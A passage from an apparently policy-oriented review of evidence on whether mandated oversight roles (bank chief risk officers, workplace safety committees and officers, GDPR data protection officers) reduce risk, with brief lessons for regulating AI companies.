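One result did favour the committees. In some versions of the comparison, the estimated chance of default within a year fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at banks forced to have a committee, a large difference given that the median was about 0.4%. But this effect did not appear at the $10 billion threshold. Also, when researchers try several measures, one will occasionally look good by luck.

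The four banks that had to appoint a CRO used the word "risk" an average of 107 times in their statements to shareholders before the change and 338 times after it. Use of the word rose almost as much at the comparison banks, from 360 to 564, so the increase at the forced banks is weak evidence of symbolic compliance.

### Why four banks cannot settle the question

With only four forced banks, one unusual bank can produce the whole result. Suppose volatility stayed the same at three of them relative to the comparison group, but rose by 1.6 points at the fourth after a risky acquisition. The average for the four would rise by 0.4 points, which is the effect the study found before it dropped the crisis years. The usual significance tests also tend to produce too many false positives when a rule affects so few firms.

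The study could also have missed a small benefit. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, even without the crisis years, the results don't rule out a fall in volatility of a tenth or more. The researchers hoped to check the result by comparing banks on either side of $50 billion, but found only two usable banks just below the threshold and one just above it.

It is also unclear how much changed inside the four banks. The study counted a bank as having a CRO only if an executive had "risk" in their title. A bank whose chief credit officer already oversaw all its risks would count as having no CRO, and could comply by changing that officer's title. Some of the four might also have appointed a CRO without the rule, because international guidance was already recommending CROs in 2010.

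The comparison banks may have changed as well. They all had someone with the title of CRO, but the new rule also specified whom that person must report to, so some of the 19 may have had to give their CRO direct access to the board for the first time. If that made them safer, the study would miss the benefit, and the forced banks would look worse by comparison. The researchers could not tell from public filings whom a CRO reported to.

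Finally, the study left out banks that failed or were bought during the period. This made the data tidier but excluded bank failures, which are the main thing a CRO is meant to prevent.

A later version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), has the same basic weakness. It again found no evidence that either a committee or a CRO affected risk. According to the researchers' own summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), they extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis, covering both committees and CROs. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%.

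If the rules had no effect, chance alone would make a few per cent of the results significant in each direction, so the 3% is about what we would expect from luck. The 14% is higher, but the 120 versions reuse the same banks, so they are not 120 separate pieces of evidence. Extra years of data also do little to fix the shortage of banks that were forced to make an appointment, and the researchers still could not run the threshold test for CROs. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), an earlier summary by one researcher's university, LeBow College of Business, describes the evidence that CROs increased risk as weak, which seems right.

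### Measuring how strong an officer is

The Dodd-Frank study treats every CRO as the same, whether the officer is one of the most powerful people in the bank or someone nobody listens to. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure the difference. In a 2010 version of their study, they scored 74 large US banks each year on five things:

- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the bank's five highest-paid executives
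- the CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether any outside director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

They combined these into an index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to items that tend to rise and fall together. The idea is that if rank, pay and an active committee usually go together, they probably reflect something in common, such as how seriously the bank takes its risk staff. With this method, researchers don't have to decide for themselves how much each item should count.

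The study left out whether a bank had a CRO because banks did not have to disclose this, so a bank that didn't mention a CRO might still have had one. The top five salaries were more reliable because the law required banks to publish them.

The CRO's status and the risk committee's experience varied widely across the sample. The CRO was an executive in about 52% of bank-years but among the five best-paid people in only about 20%. In about 77% of bank-years, no outside director on the risk committee had any banking experience.

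When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the following year was 0.62 standard deviations lower. Banks that scored well in 2006 entered the crisis with fewer of the mortgage securities that caused so much damage, and had fewer bad loans during it. The main result compares the same banks over time, so lasting differences between cautious and aggressive banks cannot explain it.

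A change of leadership could explain the result, as it could for the diversity staff that Kalev and colleagues studied. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by using each bank's earlier history to predict its current score, and the result held. But 0.62 standard deviations is a very large effect for pay and job titles alone, so the index probably also reflects how much the bank's leaders cared about risk.

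The index also omits the CRO's budget, protection from dismissal and direct access to the board, which a legislator would want to know about. It combines measures of the CRO and the committee, so a bank could improve its score by holding more committee meetings without giving the CRO any more power. High pay is an ambiguous sign of independence, since a bank might pay a CRO well for helping it take profitable risks.

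Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), as summarised by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks whose CRO reported to the board had better stock returns in 2007 and 2008. Merely having a risk committee made no difference. In those years a better return often meant a smaller loss, so this suggests that these banks had avoided some of the worst risks. But the banks had chosen their own reporting lines, so more careful boards may explain the difference.

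### How all the findings can be true

CROs with real authority could reduce risk even if forced appointments do not. Suppose a CRO with authority cuts a bank's risk by 20% and one without it has no effect. If half of the banks that appoint a CRO voluntarily give theirs authority, voluntary appointments lower risk by 10% on average. If only one in ten of the forced banks does, the rule lowers their risk by 2% on average. A study of four banks could not detect an effect that small.

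The forced banks may also have needed a CRO less. Their shares were less volatile than the other banks' before the rule, and a bank with simple, safe business may have little for a CRO to do. Research on risk committees points the same way. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that risk did not fall at banks that set up a committee because of Dodd-Frank. Banks that had set one up voluntarily did have lower risk, especially if the committee's members knew a lot about risk. Their interviews with committee chairs suggested that most committees did real work, so idle committees are probably not the whole explanation. (An earlier study by Hines and Peters, of financial firms that formed committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008, was less encouraging and found a largely symbolic effect.)

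The studies also cover different periods. Those that favour strong officers include the financial crisis, when banks that had taken less risk were much better off than their rivals. In the Dodd-Frank study, most of the years after the rule took effect were calm, and regulators were already pushing every large bank to be more careful. A CRO might therefore have had little visible effect in 2014, even one who would have prevented a disaster in 2008.

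If legally required officers fail to lower risk because they are weak, a better rule could make them stronger, but a stronger rule would mostly add cost if the banks that needed an officer already had one. Existing studies do not separate these explanations, because nobody has compared banks that had to strengthen their CRO with similar banks that did not.

### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) shows how little a rule can achieve if nobody makes sure the officer has influence. The bank served technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

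SVB had no chief risk officer (CRO) for much of the year before it failed. The previous CRO stepped down on 29 April 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), and a successor took over only in December, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023). The vacancy alone does not show that the bank failed because nobody was watching its risks.

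*Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (Federal Reserve, 2023), published seven weeks after the failure, reports that both the bank and its supervisors had concluded that the CRO lacked the experience for such a large bank. So the post was empty because SVB was looking for someone more experienced. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk staff ran the department, although many of them were new and still finding out what state it was in. Supervisors could have cited SVB for breaking the rule that it must have a CRO, but decided not to because it was searching for one.

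Most of SVB's problems started before the CRO left. The Federal Reserve found that the bank had been breaking its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. Reports of these breaches reached the board's risk committee. In March 2022, while the CRO was still in the job, the bank began to remove its hedges against rising rates.

In April, SVB dealt with the breaches by changing its risk model. The new version assumed that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer, which made holding long-term bonds look safer. This lowered SVB's measured risk without the bank selling any bonds.

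The empty post may have mattered more in the autumn. SVB was failing its own test of whether it could get through 30 days of financial stress, and in October its managers changed some of the assumptions, which lowered the test's cash requirement by about $13 billion. An experienced CRO might have objected, but the managers might have overruled the objection because their pay depended on short-term profits, regardless of risk.

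SVB's risk department had been weak for years. In 2020 supervisors wrote that it lacked authority, tools and resources, but they rated the bank's management as satisfactory. In a letter of May 2022, since made public, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator told the board that its risk committee had never met the CRO without other executives present. The committee also relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance. A CRO in that position would find it hard to tell directors that the chief executive was taking too much risk, even with a formal right to report to them.

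This does not prove that a stronger CRO would have saved SVB. We cannot know what the bank would have done with one, and the Federal Reserve's reviewers knew in hindsight which warnings mattered. JPMorgan Chase, on the other hand, had both a CRO and a risk committee when it lost about $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) took this as a sign that neither reduces risk. But JPMorgan survived, and outsiders do not know how many other bad trades its risk staff had stopped.

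## Safety officers and committees: do required appointments lower injuries?

Workplace injuries are much more common than bank failures, so researchers have more cases to study. Injury counts also depend much less than violation counts on how hard a safety officer looks.

American researchers have tested rules requiring safety committees of workers and managers, rules requiring written safety programmes, and a California rule that every employer must name someone responsible for safety. None of these studies isolates the effect of a single safety officer on injuries, but together they give some idea of which requirements help.

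### How far to trust injury counts

An injury is counted only if someone reports it. A worker with a sprained wrist may keep quiet for fear of losing the job, and an employer may leave the injury out of its log. *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), from the research organisation RAND, compares construction work across the American states. States that reported few nonfatal injuries tended to have high death rates. States with this pattern were more often in the South, and had lower wages, weaker unions and lower benefits for injured workers.

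Traffic doesn't explain the pattern, since the researchers left out deaths from road crashes, public transport accidents and violence, according to *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, a bulletin from NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research. It seems more likely that workers report fewer of their injuries where they have less to gain by reporting them.

Politicians have drawn the wrong conclusion from such figures. In 1998, when the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was considering a national rule on safety programmes, the chair of a Senate committee asked why Washington, Hawaii and California had some of the country's highest injury rates even though they already had such rules. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011) points out that all three states also had some of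 the lowest death rates.

Deaths are harder to hide, but there are too few of them for a precise test. If an industry has about 100 deaths a year in one state, the number will often rise or fall by 10 through chance alone. If a rule prevented 5% of those deaths, the effect would be undetectable in one year's figures and hard to detect even over several years.

An AI regulator could face the same difficulty. It would mainly want to prevent rare disasters, but most of the incidents it could count would be minor. A company that reported few incidents might be safe, or its staff might have stopped reporting them.

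### Four kinds of state law

The cost of compensating injured workers rose quickly in the 1980s, and many states responded with new safety laws. Smitha, Kirk and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of State Workplace Safety Laws on Occupational Injury Rates*, compared four kinds:

- Committee laws make employers, usually above a certain size, set up a safety committee of workers and managers.
- Programme laws make employers write a plan for finding and controlling hazards.
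- Loss control laws make insurers help the employers they cover to prevent accidents.
- Targeting laws put extra demands, such as a compulsory safety review, on employers with unusually many injuries or compensation claims.

The study used data on manufacturing in 42 states from 1992 to 1997. Each of its 3,286 observations covered one industry in one state in one year, such as food manufacturing in Oregon in 1994. The outcome was the rate of nonfatal injuries that led to time off work or restricted duties. The study controlled for industry, firm size, unemployment, union membership, workers' ages, compensation benefits and the number of inspections.

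The table converts their main estimates into percentages. For committees and programmes, it compares having no law with having one that covers every worker in an industry. The last column gives the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the law made no difference.

| Kind of law | Difference in injury rate | Probability if the law had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | −7.5% | 0.1% |
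| Safety programme | −4.1% | 6% |
| Loss control by insurers | −1.6% | 31% |
| Targeting of dangerous employers | +1.4% | 37% |

The apparently strong committee result rests on only a few states. *State Workers' Compensation Reform & Workplace Safety Regulations* (Smitha, Oestenstad and Brown) lists nine states with committee laws. All nine also had at least one of the other three kinds of law, and six required written programmes, so it is hard to tell which law had the effect. When the researchers dropped the less useful variables and allowed for combinations of laws, the estimated effect of a committee law rose to about 13%, or about 25% in states that also targeted dangerous employers. The estimate changes too much with the choice of model to be treated as precise.

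A state law also applies to all the industries it covers at once, so 20 industries in one state are not 20 separate tests of the law. The probabilities in the table are therefore probably too low.

Another reason for doubt is that the same model associates more OSHA inspections with more injuries, although the random inspections in California reduced them. Smitha and his colleagues explain that inspectors tend to go where injuries are already high. States may also have passed safety laws because their injury rates were high. Of the 24 states that adopted such laws between 1990 and 1997, 16 had injury rates above the national average. If so, the laws would look less effective than they were. Other reforms could have made them look more effective, because many states also limited benefits and raised the penalties for fraudulent claims in these years, which may have discouraged workers from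 reporting real injuries.

Mendeloff and colleagues are harsher. They argue that because reported injuries and deaths can move in opposite directions, a study like this may have its result backwards, and workers may face more danger in states that require safety programmes. This seems too harsh on the committee result. Eight of the nine states with committee laws were outside the South. If southern factories under-reported injuries, as southern building firms seem to have done, the states without committee laws would have looked safer than they were, and the study would have understated the benefit of committees.

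The evidence for written programmes is weaker. Smitha and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found no significant difference in injury rates, or in how fast they fell, between states that required programmes and states that did not.

### Why a committee differs from an officer

A required committee gives power to different people than a required officer does. Under the *2015 Oregon Revised Statutes*, a safety committee must have equal numbers of employees and employer representatives. The employees volunteer or are elected by their colleagues. The employer must pay them for the work and keep written records of every meeting, which the regulator can inspect.

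The 7.5% estimate for committees does not predict what a law requiring safety officers would achieve, because the two work differently. The employer normally chooses a safety officer, who depends on other people to report what is happening on the factory floor, while half the members of an Oregon committee already work there. Smitha and colleagues think committees may do well because they make people talk about hazards and suggest remedies, whereas an employer can write a safety programme and never act on it. Committees and staff also differed in the study by Kalev and colleagues, where diversity committees did more for women than full-time diversity staff did.

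How well safety committees work may depend on whether their members are protected. Inspection records from the two years before and after Oregon's committee requirement took effect in 1991 show that OSHA enforcement became considerably stronger at unionized workplaces but only slightly stronger at others. One plausible explanation is that unionized workers felt safer complaining to an inspector or pointing out hazards during a visit.

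These records measure enforcement, not injuries. Oregon also began targeting dangerous employers in 1991, which could explain part of the increase if those employers were more likely to have unions. Still, the gap suggests that a committee of AI engineers might achieve little if its members could lose their jobs for speaking up.

Since 1994, Pennsylvania has offered a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance to firms with a certified safety committee of workers and managers. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) matched firms that joined with firms that had seemed about equally likely to join but had not. Injuries fell no faster at the firms with certified committees.

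The researchers then looked at a sample of participating firms that had been audited. Injury rates fell more at firms that followed the programme's requirements well than at firms that followed them poorly. Liu and his co-authors concluded that committees probably prevent injuries, but that too few firms had complied for the programme to have an overall effect.

The second comparison is less reliable than the first, because a firm that runs its committee properly probably manages the rest of its safety well too. Even so, the results resemble those from banks, where those with strong risk officers had lower risk, but requiring banks to appoint risk officers had no clear benefit. A firm that wants only the discount can hold the meetings and ignore what the workers say.

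### California's named person

California's rule comes closer to requiring an officer. Since July 1991 every employer in the state has had to maintain a written injury prevention programme. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, the programme must identify the person or people with the authority and responsibility to carry it out. Employers must also have ways to:

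- make sure that employees work safely
- communicate with employees about hazards
- look for hazards
- investigate injuries
- correct unsafe conditions
- train employees and their supervisors.

The person in charge can be an existing manager, so many employers could comply without hiring anyone. California also required parts of such a programme before 1991, which makes the new rule's effect harder to detect.

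Mendeloff and colleagues evaluated the rule in manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care in a 2011 draft for RAND. They first compared California with other states. Reported injuries in California fell sharply after 1992, faster than in the country as a whole. But in 1993 California cut benefits for many injured workers, which gave them less reason to report injuries. The death rate, which is harder to distort, fell more slowly in California than elsewhere in the years just after the rule began.

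The researchers could still have missed a small benefit. Inspectors visit only 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces each year, so most employers had little reason to fear a visit. The researchers therefore compared inspected workplaces that were cited for breaking the rule with inspected workplaces that were not.

Citations for lacking a written programme had no detectable effect on later injuries. When a workplace had a programme but inspectors cited it for a specific failure, such as not training workers or not investigating accidents, injuries then fell by roughly 20% relative to other inspected workplaces. This estimate excludes inspections triggered by accidents, so it does not simply reflect a firm's reaction to a serious injury.

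The estimated decrease was larger after citations for poor training. The draft gives it as 44% in one place and 53% in another, but the underlying coefficient implies about 36%.

The evidence for these improvements is not strong. If citations had no effect, there would still be about a 7% chance of a result as large as the main one. A second set of data also showed no effect, although officials thought about a quarter of the required injury reports were missing from it. Workplaces cited for specific failings tended to have worse injury records beforehand, so some of them might have improved anyway.

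The study provides even less evidence on the effect of naming a responsible person. Between 1991 and early 2007, inspectors issued 599 citations for failing to name one in the industries studied, compared with 9,508 for having no written programme. Too few of the 599 workplaces had usable injury records to estimate how injuries changed after they named someone.

Insurers in California rate many firms by comparing their injury claims with those of similar firms. Among inspected firms, those that had not named anyone had somewhat worse ratings than the rest. But the difference was only weakly significant, and it does not show that naming someone would have made a firm safer, because a badly run firm might both neglect safety and fail to fill in the name.

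Naming someone is also very easy. Mendeloff and colleagues point out that an employer only had to "include the name of a person on a document" to meet the requirement. On repeat visits, inspectors found far fewer workplaces that had failed to name someone, but no fewer that had failed to train workers or investigate injuries. The difference is partly because later visits more often followed accidents, when inspectors looked harder.

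Senior officials told the researchers that many inspectors checked that a written programme existed but asked little about how it worked. Employers could buy a ready-made programme without giving it much thought. Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012), which carries RAND's announcement of the final study, reports that inspectors cited the specific requirements in only about 5% of inspections. The average fine for having no written programme was $150.

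Employers usually corrected a violation after an inspector cited it. But inspectors found violations on first-time inspections just as often in 2007 as in 1993, so the threat of a small fine did not persuade many other employers to comply before an inspection.

### Which requirements seem to matter

The California results favour specific duties over general ones. An inspector can ask when a worker last had training, who investigated last month's accident and what changed afterwards, but it is much harder to judge whether someone has "responsibility" for safety. State officials tried to make that requirement easier to test. Their guidance suggests asking workers if they can name the person in charge, which would at least show whether that person is known outside management.

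Some evidence from Pennsylvania also supports training. Mendeloff and colleagues cite a later study of about 500 firms in the state's committee programme. It found that training committee members was the strongest predictor of falling injury rates. This fits the idea that a committee needs to know what to look for, although firms that train people well may be better managed in general.

Someone also has to check compliance with specific duties. Mendeloff and colleagues considered having inspectors assess only an employer's safety programme, but worried that employers could convincingly fake compliance. They preferred that inspectors keep looking for physical hazards and then ask how the programme had let each one arise. British inspectors do something similar with the risk assessments required of employers there.

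This approach would suit AI oversight. If a company released a model that helped users break into computer systems, a regulator could ask the AI risk officer which test should have caught the problem, whether anyone ran it, and who decided to release the model. The regulator would learn more about the officer's influence from the answers than from an organisation chart. But such questions take time and expertise, so a regulator with a fixed budget would have to investigate fewer companies or incidents.

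None of these studies measured how much time the responsible person spent on safety, so they can't show whether a law should require a full-time officer. Medical Xpress equates the 20% reduction in California with about one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees, and reports that most estimates value preventing an injury at $15,000 to $50,000. The savings from injuries alone might pay for part of a manager's time, but probably not for a full-time safety officer. A workplace with 1,000 employees and the same injury rate would save ten times as much, and could more easily cover the salary.

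## Data protection officers: do they have independence and resources, and do violations fall?

California's safety rule let an employer comply by naming someone in a document. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, demands much more. It gives data protection officers (DPOs) rights against their own employers, and authorities can fine employers that ignore those rights. Europe has therefore already tried the usual remedy for weak officers, which is to strengthen their position by law. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether organisations gave their DPOs what the law requires, but very little on whether violations fell as a result.

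### What an organisation owes its DPO

Under Article 37 of the GDPR, every public body must appoint a DPO, except courts when they are judging cases. A company must appoint one if its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data (such as health records) or data about criminal convictions. A hospital chain would need a DPO, as would a company that tracks people across websites for advertisers, but a plumber with a list of customers would not. The DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor, and several organisations can share one.

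Article 38 protects the DPO's position. The organisation must:

- involve the DPO properly and in good time in everything that concerns the protection of personal data
- provide the resources that the job needs
- give the DPO no instructions about how to do the job
- not dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing it
- have the DPO report directly to the highest level of management
- make sure that the DPO's other duties create no conflict of interest.

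Article 39 lists the DPO's minimum tasks. The DPO advises on the law, monitors compliance and deals with the authority. The DPO also advises on impact assessments, the studies of risk that an organisation must carry out before high-risk processing, and monitors how the organisation does them.

Authorities can fine an organisation up to €10 million for breaking these articles, or up to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. Both limits are half those for the most serious GDPR breaches.

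Few legally required officers have this much protection in law. But the GDPR doesn't set minimum hours, a minimum budget or a minimum term of office for a DPO. The organisation decides what resources the job needs, unless an authority challenges its decision.

### Dismissal and conflicts of interest in court

The Court of Justice of the EU has ruled on when an employer can dismiss a DPO and on which other jobs a DPO can hold. The main cases on both came from Germany.

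The first involved Leistritz, an engineering company that made its head of legal affairs its DPO in February 2018. Five months later it gave the officer notice because it was reorganising and wanted to outsource its legal and data protection work. Under German law, an employer that was required to have a DPO could dismiss that person only for a serious cause, even if the dismissal had nothing to do with data protection. The GDPR forbids only dismissing DPOs for doing their job. In June 2022 the Court ruled that a country may give DPOs this extra protection, provided it doesn't undermine the aims of the GDPR. A national rule would go too far if, for example, it stopped an employer from dismissing a DPO who no longer had the necessary expertise.

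The ruling helped German DPOs, but it also showed how narrow the EU-wide protection is. In a country without a rule like Germany's, a company could remove a DPO for raising objections and say that it was reorganising. The DPO would then have to show that this was not the real reason.

The second case involved X-FAB Dresden, a chipmaker whose DPO also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The company removed the DPO because it thought the two roles conflicted. The Court ruled in February 2023 that a DPO may have other duties, but that a conflict may exist if those duties include determining the purposes and means of processing personal data. A DPO in that position would be checking their own decisions. National courts must decide case by case whether a conflict exists. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided that the chair of a works council cannot normally be the DPO,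 because the council itself decides what employee data to ask for and how to use it.

This test rules out many of the most influential people in a company. A head of marketing or a chief financial officer could easily get the chief executive's attention, but is ruled out because they usually decide how the company uses some of its data. The SEC faced a similar choice over compliance officers at investment funds, and accepted a conflict of interest to keep the officer close to the business. The GDPR puts independence first, and the DPO's influence is meant to come from the right to report to top management.

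Authorities have fined companies whose DPOs had conflicts of interest. In April 2020 the Belgian authority fined a company €50,000 because its DPO was also head of compliance, risk management and audit. In 2022 the Berlin authority announced a fine of €525,000 against a subsidiary of an online retail group. The subsidiary's DPO was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it, and so was supposed to monitor companies they ran. The authority had warned the subsidiary a year earlier, but the conflict remained.

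### What the authorities found in 2023

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities looked at how organisations treat their DPOs. Most used a common questionnaire. They approached 61,962 organisations and DPOs, and 17,490 replied. The table compares the GDPR's requirements with some results from *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*. Each median is the middle figure when the countries are ranked.

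| Requirement | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Resources | A median of 45.82% of DPOs worked full time, and 33.97% worked for several organisations |
| Minimum tasks | A median of 96.51% gave the DPO the task of advising on the law, but only 69.66% the task of monitoring impact assessments (31.38% in the lowest country) |
| No conflict of interest | In seven countries, more than 20% said the DPO belonged to the highest level of management |
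| No dismissal or penalty for doing the job | Between 0% and 4.35%, depending on the country, reported one |
| Reporting to top management | In four countries, at least 30% said they did not expect the DPO to do this |

Organisations gave 86% of the replies. They have little reason to tell a regulator that they punished their DPO, so the low figures for dismissals and penalties are hard to trust. The figures on reporting to management are more convincing because the organisations were admitting a shortcoming.

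Each country also counts equally in the medians, although one authority processed 10 replies and another 10,257. The medians might therefore overstate or understate how well off a typical DPO in Europe is.

Not every low figure shows a breach of the law. The questionnaire did not cover an organisation's size or the data it held, and a part-time DPO may be enough for a small clinic. An organisation that had never needed an impact assessment might not have assigned anyone to monitor them. But the GDPR requires every DPO to report directly to the highest level of management, whatever the organisation's size, and three authorities found DPOs who were expected to report to managers lower down. Even DPOs who did report to the top most commonly did so once or twice a year.

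The figures on conflicts of interest are also worrying. On average across the countries, about one respondent in five said the DPO helped decide how to process data, which is a warning sign under the X-FAB ruling. About as many made the DPO responsible for ensuring that processing was lawful, which the GDPR makes the organisation's job. Some law firms acted as a client's DPO and then defended the same client in court over data protection.

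Several authorities also worried that outside DPOs took on too many clients to give each one enough time. The German firms in Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews liked outside DPOs partly because their contracts were easy to cancel, which may put pressure on DPOs to be lenient. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) suggests that outside DPOs may instead interpret the law harshly and record every time a client ignores their advice, to protect their reputation with the regulator and other clients. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how many clients the DPO has and how often the regulator asks questions.

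Money can also limit an employee's independence. One authority pointed out that DPOs may avoid criticising the managers who control their budget for fear of a cut. The GDPR doesn't require an organisation to give its DPO control of a budget.

Despite these problems, ten authorities thought the overall results in their area were broadly satisfactory, while four thought awareness and compliance were low. In Ireland, Latvia and Malta, and in the EU's own institutions, respondents said their organisations generally followed the DPO's advice. This is encouraging, but an organisation can follow all the advice it receives and still avoid asking about its riskiest projects.

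Many DPOs also started with little relevant experience. The Croatian authority studied 732 of them in 2020 and 2021 and found that 54% had not worked in data protection before taking the post, and 82% wanted more training. A law that makes thousands of organisations appoint an expert at about the same time will probably produce many officers who are still learning the job.

### How authorities enforce the duty

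Ten of the participating authorities had enforced the rules on DPOs before 2023. Much of that enforcement concerned whether organisations had a DPO at all. The French authority ordered 22 municipalities to appoint one. The Slovenian authority found about 520 public bodies that had not told it who their DPO was, and took no further action once they did. Missing names were also easy to fix in California's workplaces.

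The Belgian authority went further, issuing eight decisions between April 2020 and August 2023 on subjects such as a DPO's independence, support and access to top management. In the Netherlands, the DPO's position had been a factor in several fines, but mostly because it made another offence worse. No Dutch decision had been about the DPO alone. A company that kept its other data practices in order could therefore have ignored its DPO with little risk of a Dutch fine.

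The Board that coordinated the investigation also noted that some organisations were giving their DPOs new duties under other EU laws, including the AI Act. It warned that this could create more conflicts of interest and leave DPOs with even less time. An officer who already works part time for several organisations might struggle to oversee their AI systems too.

### Benefits that French DPOs see

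The French regulator, the CNIL, has made the most direct attempt to show that DPOs are worth having. Its *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) uses a January 2024 survey of 3,625 respondents and interviews with ten DPOs whom the French DPO association put forward.

The clearest benefit was commercial. Of the DPOs surveyed, 42% said their presence helped the company win contracts, and this rose to 50% among those the company consulted regularly. Customers treat a DPO as a sign that a supplier takes data protection seriously. This gives a company a reason to have a DPO, but not necessarily one with influence, because customers can see the title much more easily than the influence. The higher figure among regularly consulted DPOs suggests that influence may still help win contracts.

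Some of the interviews included measurements. One DPO said that the share of staff who clicked on suspicious links fell from 21% to 5% after training on fraudulent emails. Another said that deleting unnecessary data had saved €400,000 in server costs at a company with a turnover of €150 million. These examples illustrate how a DPO can help, but the profession's association chose the interviewees, and an IT department could have run the same training without a DPO.

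DPOs at larger companies, and at companies that saw compliance as an opportunity, were more likely to say they helped to prevent fines and data breaches. 58% of the DPOs worked for a company that saw compliance as an opportunity, and 42% for one that saw it as a constraint. Company size made little difference to this attitude. About 57% of DPOs in small companies and 61% of those in large ones worked for a company that saw compliance as an opportunity.

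The CNIL calls the benefits a return on investment because DPOs with more resources also reported more benefits. But a company that cares about privacy may both pay for a good DPO and avoid violations for other reasons. The survey can't separate these explanations because it relied on DPOs' own views of what they had achieved and had no comparison group of companies without a DPO.

The 42% matter more for anyone considering a mandate, because companies that see compliance as a constraint are more likely to need a legal requirement, while those that see it as an opportunity might well appoint a DPO without one. DPOs at companies that saw compliance as a constraint reported fewer benefits. The banks and the Pennsylvania safety committees followed much the same pattern. The CNIL's analysis also combines compulsory and voluntary appointments, so it doesn't show what happened at companies that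 appointed a DPO only because they had to.

### What privacy professionals say moves companies

The campaign group noyb surveyed more than 1,000 data protection professionals at European companies and got much more negative answers. In its *DPO survey* (2024), 74% said that authorities inspecting an average company that handles user data would find "relevant violations".

A large company may use personal data in hundreds of ways. If it had 100 separate uses, each with a 2% chance of a relevant violation, the chance of at least one would be about 87%. So the 74% figure doesn't mean that 74% of companies routinely ignore the law. In the same survey, 59% thought that most companies mostly complied with the GDPR's core rules, and most respondents thought the GDPR had significantly improved how companies handle data.

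The answers about pressure are probably more reliable, because respondents were describing their own experience. Sales and marketing staff had pressed 46% of them to limit compliance, and senior managers had pressed 32%. Some 56% found it hard to convince the marketing department to make changes, and 38.5% found it hard to convince senior managers. The authorities' investigation, by contrast, found very few reports of DPOs being punished. Both findings could be accurate, since a manager can pressure a DPO without threatening dismissal.

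noyb also asked what would make companies comply better:

- 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would influence its decision makers.
- 61.5% said that a fine on another organisation would.
- 52% said that another company's loss of reputation already had a positive effect.
- 46% said that guidelines from the European Data Protection Board were not influential, and 23% found them somewhat influential.

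If the small gap between the first two figures is accurate, one well-publicised fine could affect many companies that the authority never investigates, and DPOs could cite that fine when arguing with their own managers.

noyb has a clear interest in these results. It brings complaints against companies, wants authorities to impose more fines, and had more than 800 cases of its own, most of which had been pending for over two years. People who are frustrated with weak enforcement may also be more willing to answer its questions. And the figures on fines are respondents' predictions about their managers, which nobody has checked against what the managers did. They fit what California's random safety inspections found, but the inspections are much better evidence because researchers counted injuries.

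### Why nobody knows whether violations fell

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of appointing a DPO on data breaches, fines, complaints or website tracking. This is surprising, because the requirement has applied to hundreds of thousands of organisations for more than eight years.

The biggest obstacle to measuring the effect of data protection officers (DPOs) is that the GDPR changed many other things on the same day. According to *Before and after GDPR* (2021), it introduced stricter standards for consent, new governance duties and much larger fines. The study compared tracking in nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found only limited change. If tracking had fallen sharply, it would have been impossible to tell how much DPOs contributed. The limited change doesn't show that DPOs fail either, because many app developers are small or based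 outside Europe and may never have had one.

The number of reported data breaches is also an imperfect measure of violations. The GDPR made companies report serious breaches to the authorities, and reports rose afterwards. An expert cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons said the rise showed greater awareness of the law. A good DPO may also raise the count by finding more breaches.

A DPO could lower or raise the number of complaints without changing the number of violations. Organisations must publish their DPO's contact details, and a customer who can reach the DPO may never need to complain to an authority. But the DPO may also tell customers about rights they didn't know they had, which could lead to more complaints. Fines are a weak measure too, because they are rare and authorities choose which companies to investigate. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, imposed 87 in 2024,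 in a country with millions of businesses.

Website tracking is a more promising measure. A researcher can visit thousands of sites with an automated browser and record which ones install tracking cookies before the visitor agrees. The result doesn't depend on whether the company's DPO is looking for problems. But this measure covers only one kind of violation, and would miss, for example, an employer that secretly monitored its staff.

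Researchers would also need a comparison group. They could compare Italian firms, which had no duty to appoint a DPO before the GDPR, with German firms, many of which already had one. But the two countries had not enforced earlier privacy law equally strictly, so the GDPR's other changes may have affected their firms differently. Changes to Germany's own rules offer a better comparison.

### Germany plans to drop its own requirement

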